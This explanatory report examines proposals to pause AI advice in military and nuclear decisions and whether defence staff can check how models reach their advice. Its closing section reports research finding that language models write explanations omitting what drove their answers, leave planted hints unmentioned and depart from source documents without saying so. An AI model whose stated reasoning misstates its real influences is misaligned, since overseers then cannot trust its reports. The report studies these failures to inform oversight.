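# Proposals to pause AI in military and strategic decisions, and whether governments can scrutinise AI advice on national security

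## What is AI advice on strategic decisions, and what would it mean to pause it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) advice on strategic decisions means the assessments, forecasts and recommendations that AI systems give to the political leaders and top commanders who decide whether, when or how far to use force. A person still makes the decision, with the software as one source of information. Such software is usually called a decision-support system. Simple versions date from the 1970s, but since late 2024 the United States has added large language models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to requests. Some researchers, campaigners and officials now want governments to halt parts of this use, partly because neither defence staff nor elected overseers can work out how the systems reach their conclusions.

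The most serious strategic decision is the resort to force, when a state begins a war or a military intervention. Civilian leaders usually make this decision, but Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) point out in *Integrators at war* that military staff, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and democratic control institutions also take part. Advice passes through many people before it reaches a leader, and AI can be used at most of these steps.

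### How advice reaches a leader

A minister cannot watch a foreign army's missile sites in person. *AI and expertise*, Martin's article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as leaders delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a service. The work has five steps: collecting data, filtering and fusing it, assessing it, setting out options, and deciding.

Collection means gathering satellite photographs, intercepted messages and information from human sources. AI helps mainly by recognising objects and faces. A vision model can pick out tanks or aircraft in a live sensor feed, which Müller and colleagues class as low-level analysis that junior staff would otherwise do. Clearview AI gathered faces from the internet for a recognition system it offered to Ukraine. The company claims to have 2 billion images from Russian social media alone, but *Stop Saying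 "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system's reliability remains unclear.

Agencies collect far more than anyone can read, so the next steps are filtering and fusion, in which software discards most of the material and combines the rest into one picture. MetaConstellation, a product of the US data-analysis company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Palantir says the product can also answer questions in plain English and alert staff when events match a rule they have set. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it.

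At the assessment step, analysts work out what the picture means. Machine-learning software can find patterns in an enemy's movements or communications, and suppliers advertise language models for drafting the briefing. At the options step, a system can generate courses of action, estimate their consequences and rank them. Müller and colleagues would otherwise expect senior analysts to do this work. A person carries out the fifth step, but which options are listed, and in what order, can affect what that person does. Wood and colleagues cite such framing effects as a reason to fear that decision support may undermine careful judgement.

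### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A defence minister learns that a rival has moved 60,000 troops to the border for what it calls an annual exercise. She asks her staff whether the exercise is cover for an attack. Satellites and listening posts have produced 40,000 items in a week. Filtering software passes 900 of them to the analysts, and a vision model finds two field hospitals among the tents. A language model then writes a one-page summary. A forecasting model puts the chance of an attack within ten days at 14 per cent, and a planning program ranks four options: put air defences on alert, send two brigades to the border, call the rival's capital, or destroy the bridges before the troops can cross. An analyst and a general read the page, initial it and send it to the minister.

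The forecasting model's figure of 14 per cent could come from three numbers: one exercise of this size in 50 has turned into an attack, field hospitals appear before 80 per cent of real attacks, and they also appear in 10 per cent of harmless exercises. Out of 1,000 exercises, 20 would then lead to attacks, and 16 of those would include field hospitals. So would 98 of the 980 harmless exercises. The chance of an attack when field hospitals appear is therefore 16 in 114, or 14 per cent. If the true starting rate is one in 20 instead of one in 50, the chance is 40 in 135, or about 30 per cent.

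The minister sees only the result. With a model this simple, she can ask her analyst where the figure came from and challenge any of the three numbers behind it. A model that has learnt from thousands of past cases may have no such short list of numbers for the analyst to give her.

Events may also fail to show whether the advice was good. Müller and colleagues discuss a similar case, a pre-emptive strike based on an AI reading of troop movements, and call the reading near-impossible to falsify. They contrast it with cryptography, where a failure becomes clear once the enemy reads a message and acts on it. If the minister destroys the bridges, nobody learns whether the troops would have crossed. If she waits and nothing happens, that result is consistent with a forecast of either 14 or 30 per cent. A long run of forecasts would separate the good model from the bad one, but few governments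 face enough such crises to produce one.

### Which decisions, and which software

In the example, whether to attack the bridges is a strategic decision, while which missile should hit which span is a battlefield decision. They fall under different law. The United Nations Charter restricts when states may use force, and international humanitarian law governs how armed forces fight once a war has begun. The same software may serve both kinds of decision, which is one reason public accounts of military AI often treat them as one.

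Decision support also differs from automated response in that a person has at least the formal opportunity to say no. If the minister's government had linked its air defences or cyber weapons to software that acts on warning signs by itself, the minister would have no page to initial. Clashes between uncrewed submarines could start a war this way without anyone choosing it.

Early decision-support systems followed decision trees that programmers wrote by hand, so a patient reader could trace a recommendation back through the branches. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces American military use to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, a late-1980s program that worked out how to transport people and supplies. Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with patterns that the software extracts from examples. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began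 in 2017, applied it to drone footage. Language models followed from a design that Google researchers published the same year. Unlike the earlier systems, they are general-purpose, so the same model can summarise intercepts and draft war plans.

Wood and colleagues argue that, given this variety, critics should name the system they object to instead of objecting to "AI", since an objection to one system often doesn't hold for another. A pause on all military AI would cover both the software that schedules lorries and the software that estimates whether a neighbouring country is about to invade.

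### From the battlefield to the war-room

Most debate about military AI has concerned weapons that select their own targets and software that recommends targets to people. In *Computer says, “war”*, their introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) want scholars and governments to pay attention to the "war-room" where leaders deliberate before any fighting starts.

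Erskine and Miller expect four kinds of trouble when AI informs strategic decisions. Deterrence relies on each side expecting human fear and restraint from the other, and machines have neither. Leaders may accept a computer's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias, and lose the habit of judging for themselves. A state that went to war based on a model's output might be unable to explain its decision to its citizens or to other states. The institutions that adopt these systems will also change, perhaps for the worse. Diplomats have rarely discussed limits on this use of AI. In Erskine and Miller's reading, the political declaration on military AI that 51 countries had signed by November 2023 deals with weapons and the conduct of war.

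It is harder to say how soon all this will matter. Erskine and Miller call more direct AI contributions to decisions for war "imminent and inevitable", yet they concede in the same article that their proposal remains speculative. They base their prediction on the spread of AI through courts, medicine and aviation, its apparent usefulness in judging threats, each state's wish to keep up with its rivals, and technology companies' new eagerness for military work. These are good reasons to expect more use, but weak evidence of how much a head of government will rely on AI. A supplier's promise to help "decision-makers" is weaker evidence still. The indirect route is better established, since AI already helps collect and analyse the intelligence leaders use.

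### What is documented in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that the United States began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, confirmed on 11 March that AI tools were sifting data so that "our leaders can cut through the noise". He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He named no system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

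A day later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more specific in a speech at Palantir's own conference. He said that Palantir's Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven, merged many sources into a single picture of the battlefield and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). So officials have confirmed that AI was used at the options step, but the options concerned how to strike a target, not whether to fight Iran.

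Another confirmed use of AI is in the filtering step. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a congressional committee in May that his special operations troops had used AI "bots" to turn top-secret intelligence into a version with a lower classification within seconds, so that they could share it with drone operators (Japan Today, *As Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*). The software therefore helped determine what the operators saw, even though the task sounds clerical.

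The CIA offers the clearest case at the assessment step. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April that the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). This is the agency's own claim, and one report doesn't show that the CIA does this routinely. The agency's 300 AI projects over the previous year were trials, and the assistants meant to help analysts draft assessments and check findings on every platform are still only planned. Ellis also said that humans would keep making the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

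The role of Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, is less certain. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Of these uses, simulating battle scenarios comes closest to strategic planning. Klare writes that Claude and Maven together can draw up target lists and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) contradicts this, saying that Claude seems to be an add-on that links Maven's other parts and makes them easier to operate, and that it does not itself recommend targets. That conclusion is partly an inference from the fact that much of Maven is older than any language model. In early March, George Washington University's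 *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude.

A contract to supply AI to the military doesn't show that leaders take the AI's advice. Anthropic won a Pentagon award worth $200 million in July 2025, which proves only that the Pentagon wanted the technology. Scale AI, another American supplier, promotes a version of Meta's Llama model for planning operations and "understanding adversary vulnerabilities", but this sales description doesn't show how the military uses the model.

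Counts of users are also hard to interpret. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, put the Pentagon's total number of AI users at about 1.5 million in May 2026. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* gives the same figure for June, but as the number of *daily* users of one platform, GenAI.mil. Either way, the figure combines people who use AI for office chores with those who use it for military planning.

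Mishra and colleagues describe experiments that come closer to strategy, including AI prototypes for wargaming and military simulations that researchers at Xi'an Technological University in China generated with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Mishra and colleagues treat the precise prediction of wars and their outcomes as a hypothetical future capability. In June 2026 President Trump directed national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI for intelligence and warfighting (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

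The evidence that AI is used is solid for filtering and for battlefield options, and thinner for assessment. There is no evidence that it is used in the final step of advising a leader, and no official quoted here has said that a model recommended for or against a war. But a president who reads a human-written brief may still depend on what software kept or discarded three steps earlier.

### What a pause would and would not stop

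A moratorium is an agreed or self-imposed halt to an activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met, whereas a ban is permanent. In the invented case, a moratorium might prevent the minister from receiving the probability and the ranked options until independent examiners had tested both models on past crises.

A human-control rule would let AI keep advising and require only that a person approve any action. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle does not prevent AI from filtering the warning data, writing the assessment or ranking the possible responses. A general slowdown of AI development would delay new and more capable models for everyone, but a minister's staff would go on using the model they already had.

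Anyone who proposes a moratorium must also say which steps it covers. A moratorium on only the ranked options would leave the filter that cut 40,000 items to 900 running unseen. If the moratorium covered every step, analysts would have to sort all 40,000 items by older methods in the week when the minister most needs an answer.

Stopping the use of an AI system also takes time. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use, and Central Command reportedly used it in the strikes on Iran hours later. The Pentagon then gave its forces 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. This was a change of supplier rather than a moratorium, but a government that tried to pause AI use during a crisis could expect a similar delay.

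One of the two main claims behind the case for a pause is that nobody can properly scrutinise the advice. Erskine and Miller make this claim about nuclear decisions, where they fear that leaders will merely endorse outputs they can "neither understand nor effectively audit". An audit is an examination of a system, its data, its records and its results by someone able to find and report faults. Scrutiny is the wider power to question advice, demand reasons and hold someone answerable, so it could still be possible to scrutinise the officials who rely on a model even if nobody can scrutinise the model itself.

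The other claim is that governments should therefore pause the use of such advice. This does not follow from the first claim alone, because ministers have long acted on human intelligence whose sources they could not check. An advocate of a pause also has to show that AI makes this problem worse and that milder remedies would not be enough.

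## Who has proposed a pause, and what would each proposal stop?

Few people who want to restrain military AI ask for a moratorium on AI advice. More often they want to ban particular uses, such as picking targets, or ensure that a person makes the final decision. The most detailed call for a moratorium concerns nuclear weapons.

### Keeping neural networks out of nuclear command

Alice Saltini, a specialist in AI and nuclear decision-making, wants all nine nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical systems in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 is the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. A neural network is machine-learning software that adjusts many internal weights as it trains. Saltini's commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, is undated, but it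 refers to the 2023 preparatory meeting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as upcoming, which places it in 2023.

Saltini illustrates the danger with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029. For four years the United States has relied on a neural network to detect missile launches. Its developers trained it on synthetic data, and it has spotted every test launch. Then it reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. An operator assesses the warning but has no time to verify it, and the United States decides to counterattack. There were no missiles, and nobody can establish why the system reported them.

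A perfect record like this one is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the system had classified 300 test launches without a mistake (the number is not Saltini's). A system that errs once in 100 cases would still classify all 300 correctly about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. The tests also wouldn't show how the system handles conditions they didn't include. In Saltini's story, some people blame an odd mix of weather and a routine submarine drill.

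Saltini gives four technical reasons for a halt. People can't trace how a network turns its input into a prediction. Networks sometimes produce confident outputs that their data does not support. An enemy can corrupt the training data or craft inputs that fool the system. There is so little real data that developers would have to train largely on synthetic examples. Only the first reason concerns opacity, so a network whose workings people could fully trace might still be unfit for the job.

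The moratorium would cover warning systems and decision support inside NC3, but would leave in place the older rule-based software that nuclear forces already use. It would not cover the models that assessed troop movements for the defence minister in the earlier example, unless they also contributed to nuclear warnings. The moratorium's scope depends on which NC3 systems count as critical, which Saltini doesn't define.

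Her text gives three different conditions for ending the pause. She first says that neural networks must become "fully explainable" and shed their technical limitations. Later, she says that states must study and reduce the risks and adopt formal regulations. By the end, she would accept either robust criteria for deployment or substantial improvements in interpretability and reliability. These conditions are very different, because full explainability may never be achieved, while diplomats could agree on deployment criteria within a few years for models that nobody yet understands.

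Saltini expects some of the nine states to refuse even to talk. She would begin with the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and use the treaty's regular meetings. Her model is the American halt to nuclear testing in 1992. She specifies no inspectors or method of verification. States would use the moratorium to discuss verification, so at first they would have to trust each other to comply.

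Saltini's later work is more selective. In a report on the five states' views, she urged them to "swiftly impose a moratorium" on integrating high-risk AI models, and laid the basis for a framework to judge which models those are. A panel in Vienna discussed the report on 21 March 2024, according to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024). In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), she accepted that cautious use could improve intelligence collection and situational awareness. The European Leadership Network's *Alice Saltini* page describes that brief as a call for better risk assessment and for thresholds on integration. Thresholds would allow some systems that the 2023 moratorium on neural networks would have stopped.

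### Zala's unilateral moratoriums

Benjamin Zala of Monash University also wants moratoriums, but he gives them only one sentence in a policy brief on AI and nuclear command. He writes that unilateral measures, "such as moratoriums, should continue and be expanded". He doesn't name a moratorium, a state that observes one, or a condition for ending it. Erskine published the brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the policy report of an Australian research project on AI and decisions for war.

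The word "continue" implies that some moratoriums already exist. But the nuclear powers' best-known statements on the subject promise human control or human involvement, and none halts the use of AI. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects these pledges from the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia. If Zala means these pledges, he is using "moratorium" loosely.

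His other, more precise advice is to limit what governments use AI-assisted warning data for, giving priority to working out how to evade an incoming attack and spotting anomalies for arms-control verification. He would also extend risk assessments to early-warning intelligence, including intelligence from non-nuclear allies, and to non-nuclear weapons that can threaten a nuclear deterrent, such as precision missiles and anti-satellite weapons. These measures would restrict some advice to leaders without stopping the systems that produce it.

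### The civil-society statement on the kill chain

In June 2026 a coalition called for a halt to AI in the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Amnesty International and the digital-rights group Access Now wrote the statement, according to Access Now's *Sign on form for statement on AI in warfare* (2026). They published it on 15 June and updated it on 23 June (CADE, *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*, 2026). The 137 organisations and 165 individuals who signed Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* include dozens of people who work at Google or OpenAI.

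CADE's statement calls on states to halt the use of AI in military targeting and to disclose how they use AI in hostilities. It also calls on companies to stop supplying decision-support systems for kill chains and human targeting. These demands are narrower than the statement's headline, which suggests a halt to all military AI. Neither halt has an end date or a condition for lifting it, so in practice both are indefinite bans.

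A separate demand is conditional. Until accountability, human control, oversight and transparency become possible, companies should not sell or export decision-support AI "for non-lethal purposes", including language models, for use in military decision-making. This is the closest the statement comes to a moratorium on advice. On a natural reading, it covers a model that drafts threat assessments for a general.

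The demand still has several gaps. It binds companies but not states, so a military could build its own model. It covers selling and exporting but not servicing, which the demand about targeting does cover, so a supplier could arguably maintain a language model it had already sold. It mentions *military* decision-making, which may leave out a civilian service such as the CIA. Its standard for accountability is humanitarian and human rights law, and it doesn't mention the United Nations Charter, which governs the decision to start a war. The text is mainly about strikes in Gaza and Iran, and its wording fits that subject better than a cabinet's deliberations.

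Companies would judge their own contracts and decline those whose risks they cannot prevent, and nobody would inspect for compliance. The proposal expresses doubt that a supplier can do much after it has signed, and cites reports that Google and Amazon suspended their terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. But refusing to sell prevents a use only if no other supplier takes the contract.

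Other campaigners ask for less. In an August 2026 column in The Progressive, a member of MPower Change, an American campaign group, urged governments to stop using AI in targeting but asked only for "meaningful oversight" of other military uses. This would allow AI advice to leaders to continue.

### Geiss's technical thresholds

Robin Geiss directs UNIDIR, the United Nations' research institute on disarmament. In a lecture at Tsinghua University in Beijing, given on or before 30 June 2026, he suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He said the United States and China should discuss it, "if I could make a wish". Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports the idea in a few lines and gives no example of a threshold, no duration and no way of checking compliance.

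Unlike the other proposals, this one would stop the next step and leave current practice alone. Whether it would restrict advice depends on what the scientists chose to measure. A model that ranks options for a president would not be affected by a limit on how fast software may act without approval, but it could be greatly affected by a limit on how far a model may shape nuclear decisions.

Geiss offered the idea as a fallback. He thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the present climate, though he saw broad agreement that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. On 20 October he warned journalists in New York that AI was on its way to "crowding out human decision-making", including in the nuclear domain. According to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), the remedies he described there were voluntary guidelines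 for companies, an agreed vocabulary and work on misuse by armed groups, and did not include a moratorium.

### What the Rome Declaration asks for

The Rome Declaration came out of a conference at the Vatican in July 2026 with more than 200 participants, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear experts and staff of the main AI companies (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Over a dozen laureates signed it in Rome on 16 July (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*). Its text, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls for a ban, human control and a slowdown, each applying to something different, but does not call for a pause in AI military advice.

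The simplest demand is for human control: an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A treaty would impose this ban by prohibiting the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve meaningful human control. The proposed slowdown covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, wherever people use them. Under this proposal, governments, companies and international organisations would use verification and evaluations to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

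The scope of the proposed ban depends almost entirely on the word "reckless", which the declaration does not define. A government that regards its own integration of AI as careful could sign the treaty and change nothing, but the text also supports a stricter reading, in which letting a language model rank nuclear options is reckless even if a president chooses among them.

The declaration also does not explain how states would check one another's compliance with the treaty. It asks nuclear states to carry out "fail-safe reviews" of their own forces, to reduce the risk that AI could seize or manipulate them. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), expects treaty talks to take time and wants crisis hotlines and notifications of exercises to go ahead in the meantime. He also says that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI produced an assessment,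 be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the time and authority to disregard it.

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, spoke at the same conference and was more specific. He thinks it is necessary but insufficient to have a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a recommendation before it takes effect. He worries that a president with minutes to decide could receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. Kimball would therefore bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new targets during a nuclear conflict. AI could still help with early warning, but only if it had no physical connection to launch authority. Nuclear states would report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI. These limits would be permanent and would remove one kind of strategic advice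 more clearly than any of the moratoriums.

Melissa Parke (2023) opposes applying AI to nuclear weapons at all. She wants states to eliminate the weapons themselves, so a temporary halt would not satisfy her.

### Has anyone proposed pausing advice on going to war?

None of these proposals specifically calls for governments to pause AI advice on whether to go to war. None comes from a government or a legislator, though some national parliament may have a little-known bill on the subject. The United Nations and the Red Cross jointly called for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, as Keaten reported for the Associated Press. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command urges nuclear states to publish policies that keep such systems under human control, but it would not stop AI from informing a decision.

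The closest scholarly proposal is an article on AI and nuclear warfare from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025). It urged policymakers not to use language models "for real-world decision-making in these contexts" until there is more detailed research. The reason is that early studies found that the models lean towards escalation, and too little is known about how they behave. This condition is easier to meet than Saltini's, since researchers can study how a model behaves without being able to explain why. It is also vague, because the article does not specify how much research would be enough, and "decision-making" could mean either advising people or replacing them.

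Researchers who study the decision to go to war have mostly recommended safeguards rather than a pause. Erskine's project on the subject ran for two and a half years, and none of its five briefs on the displacement of human judgement recommends pausing AI advice on going to war. The law professor Ashley Deeks advises states not to replace humans with machines unless the machines are more accurate. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, who work on engineering at the Australian National University, want trained experts to assess the risks when a government introduces decision support and to identify in advance the events that require a new assessment.

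Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that a rival is acting out of fear, and that their own conduct may have caused that fear. Leaders would lose this potential benefit under a pause. It is unproven, since the evidence is theory and thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban missile crisis. But the possibility explains why a scholar who takes the dangers seriously may still not want the advice to stop.

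### The argument behind the proposals

The various demands for a halt draw on an argument with five premises:

1. The stakes are extreme. A bad strategic decision can start a war, even a nuclear one.
2. Errors may be irreversible. Nobody can recall a missile strike after it has landed.
3. People cannot adequately check the systems, so a mistake may reach a leader unnoticed.
4. Competition rewards haste. Each state fears that a rival will gain an advantage if it waits.
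5. A pause buys time to improve the systems, to agree rules, or both.

High stakes, irreversible errors and a lack of checks are reasons to keep software away from a decision, but they support a permanent ban as much as a moratorium. Only the claim about time is a reason to prefer a moratorium. Competition explains why states might need to stop together instead of each relying on its own caution.

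The table shows what each proposal would do and which premises it relies on.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Who must act | What would end it | How others would check | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saltini, 2023 | Neural networks in critical NC3 systems | Nine nuclear-armed states, perhaps five at first | Criteria for deployment, or much better interpretability and reliability | Left for talks during the pause | All five |
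| Zala, in Erskine | Not specified, within AI and nuclear command | Individual states | Not stated | Not stated | Extreme stakes; time helps |
| Access Now and Amnesty, on targeting | AI in targeting and the kill chain | States and companies | Nothing stated | States disclose their use of AI | Irreversible errors; no adequate checks |
| Access Now and Amnesty, on other decision support | Sales of AI for military decision-making | Companies | Accountability, human control, oversight and transparency | Not stated | No adequate checks; time helps |
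| RSIS | Language models in real-world decisions related to nuclear war | Policymakers | More detailed research | Not stated | Extreme stakes; too little testing so far; time helps |
| Geiss, as Yang reports | Systems beyond thresholds that scientists set | The United States and China | Not stated | Not stated | Extreme stakes; haste; time helps |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, proposed treaty | "Reckless" integration of AI into nuclear command | States that join the treaty | Nothing; it is a ban | Not stated, beyond states' reviews of their own forces | Extreme stakes; irreversible errors |
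| Kimball | AI selection of nuclear targets; links between AI warning and launch | Nuclear-armed states | Nothing; the limits are permanent | Reports to an expert body | Extreme stakes; irreversible errors; no adequate checks |

One difficulty with Zala's proposal is that a state that stops alone gives its rivals whatever advantage the software brings. A unilateral moratorium therefore makes sense only if that advantage is small or others are likely to follow. The demand on companies has a similar problem, because a government can change supplier, as the Pentagon did after the dispute with Anthropic.

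Geiss's proposal depends on people being able to check AI systems at least in part, because scientists could not enforce a threshold without some way to tell whether a model had crossed it. They might be able to tell by testing what the model does, even if its inner workings stay obscure. The proposal would be of little use to someone who thinks the models are too opaque to test.

The proposals also differ in what would have to happen during a pause. Saltini's moratorium would need either progress in research or an agreement on criteria, and it would let research continue while keeping the results out of NC3. Some of the civil-society statement's demands require no scientific progress, since a parliament could order more transparency and oversight next year. The statement says its concerns about targeting go beyond malfunctions to the way AI transforms military operations, so a more reliable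 or explainable model would not resolve them.

The claim that people cannot check AI systems matters most to the case for pausing AI advice. The irreversibility of a mistaken nuclear launch is enough to justify reserving that decision for a human. But people can correct a mistaken briefing until somebody acts on it, so advocates of a moratorium on AI briefings must show that the analyst, the general and the minister would probably fail to catch the mistake in time.

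## Can defence staff check how an AI model reached its advice?

Defence staff can only partly check how an AI model reached its advice. They can often check the sources behind its claims and measure how well it does everyday tasks. They can learn much less about why it gave a particular answer, a problem known as opacity, and very little about how reliable it is in rare crises.

Suppose the defence minister in the invented example asks why the page on her desk gives the chance of an attack as 14 per cent. Her staff could examine the photographs and intercepts the page is based on, the explanation the model writes when they ask for one, the calculations inside the model, or its record on earlier cases. A good result on one of these checks doesn't make up for a poor result on another. For example, a summary can cite every source correctly and still contain a bad forecast, and a model with a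 good record can give a false account of how it works.

### The sources behind a claim

Sources are the easiest thing to check. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant extracts to a language model. The model then writes an answer from them. If the minister's page cites an intercept as evidence that the field hospitals have arrived, an analyst can read the intercept.

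Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American intelligence agencies' analysis to be objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. A US Air Force unit expects that summaries by language models may become essential to analysts. But in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the unit lists how to verify that such summaries meet the directive as an open research question.

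Analysts need to open the documents, because a model may not report what a document contains. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which models often rejected the content of the source texts they were given. In 65.1 per cent of the cases with readable reasoning, Anthropic's Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an answer that did not follow it. OpenAI's GPT-4o more often departed from the source without any sign of this in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 followed the source in 81.3 per cent of cases. An intelligence analyst often needs an exact account of a hostile government's false claims, so a model that corrects them has failed at the task, however responsible its reasoning looks. Comparing the summary with the document would reveal this failure, which someone reading only the reasoning could miss.

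Checking the sources that the page cites cannot reveal an important intercept among the 39,100 items that the filter discarded. It can show that a document supports a sentence, but not that the document influenced the forecast. If the model relied on something it learned in training, there may be no document to check.

### Why a network's weights do not read as reasons

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. During training, software compares the output with the desired answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. People design this procedure but don't choose the weights, and no weight is labelled with a meaning such as "field hospitals suggest an attack".

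Networks can also store several concepts in the same few numbers, which researchers call superposition. A toy network might store three concepts in two numbers. Field hospitals add (1, 0) to the total, fuel convoys add (−0.5, 0.87) and troop trains add (−0.5, −0.87). Hospitals and convoys together give (0.5, 0.87). An engineer who looks only at the first number sees 0.5 and cannot tell whether it means hospitals and convoys together or a weak sign of hospitals alone. If all three appear at once, the total is (0, 0), the same as if none had appeared. The network would work well as long as the three rarely appeared together, but it would miss them when they did, which is the situation that most worries the minister.

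Real models are far larger. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model that has 3,584 such numbers at each of its 42 layers for every fragment of text. Nobody has a list of the concepts these numbers encode.

A language model also works along many paths at the same time, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Asked for the square root of 144, it may simultaneously recall the answer, calculate it and match it to similar problems. A written explanation would usually describe only one of these paths. Much of the evidence comes from smaller models, but Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch between explanation and calculation to persist in larger ones because they share the same basic design.

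### The reasons a model writes

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. These steps are output from the same network as the answer and may or may not reflect what drove it, though an officer might reasonably take them to be the model's reasons.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup table. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, so a reader had no reason to be suspicious.

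A common way to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint in the question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a particular answer, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The average was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with its user. In a defence ministry, a staff officer who mentioned what the minister expected could change the model's assessment. If the same rate applied there, the stated reasons would omit this influence in nearly half of such cases.

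The exact rates are uncertain. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that hint tests can overstate the problem. Staff would also miss most of what the models disclose if a briefing contained only the final answer. In a cruder keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers.

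Jia and Mu tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, planted an error in one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. On easy school mathematics, Gemma-2-9B followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, which suggests that the written steps had little effect on the answer. On a set of hard reasoning problems, it did so 40.9 per cent of the time.

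Judging whether a military exercise is cover for an attack is presumably closer to the hard problems. If so, the model's written steps would be more informative, but a false statement in a retrieved document could also carry through to the conclusion. Jia and Mu tested only small models, and they did not test whether the written steps reflect everything that happens inside the model.

Even when some steps matter, readers have trouble telling which. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reran small models many times from each point in their reasoning on mathematics problems. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same because both began by raising a possible mistake. One made no difference to the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52 to about 94 per cent. Other language models judging the text identified the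 important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. In 61 per cent of one model's responses in its reasoning mode, the correct answer was already the likely outcome at the first step and remained so, which means a reader would see the model apparently working towards a conclusion that was largely settled at the start.

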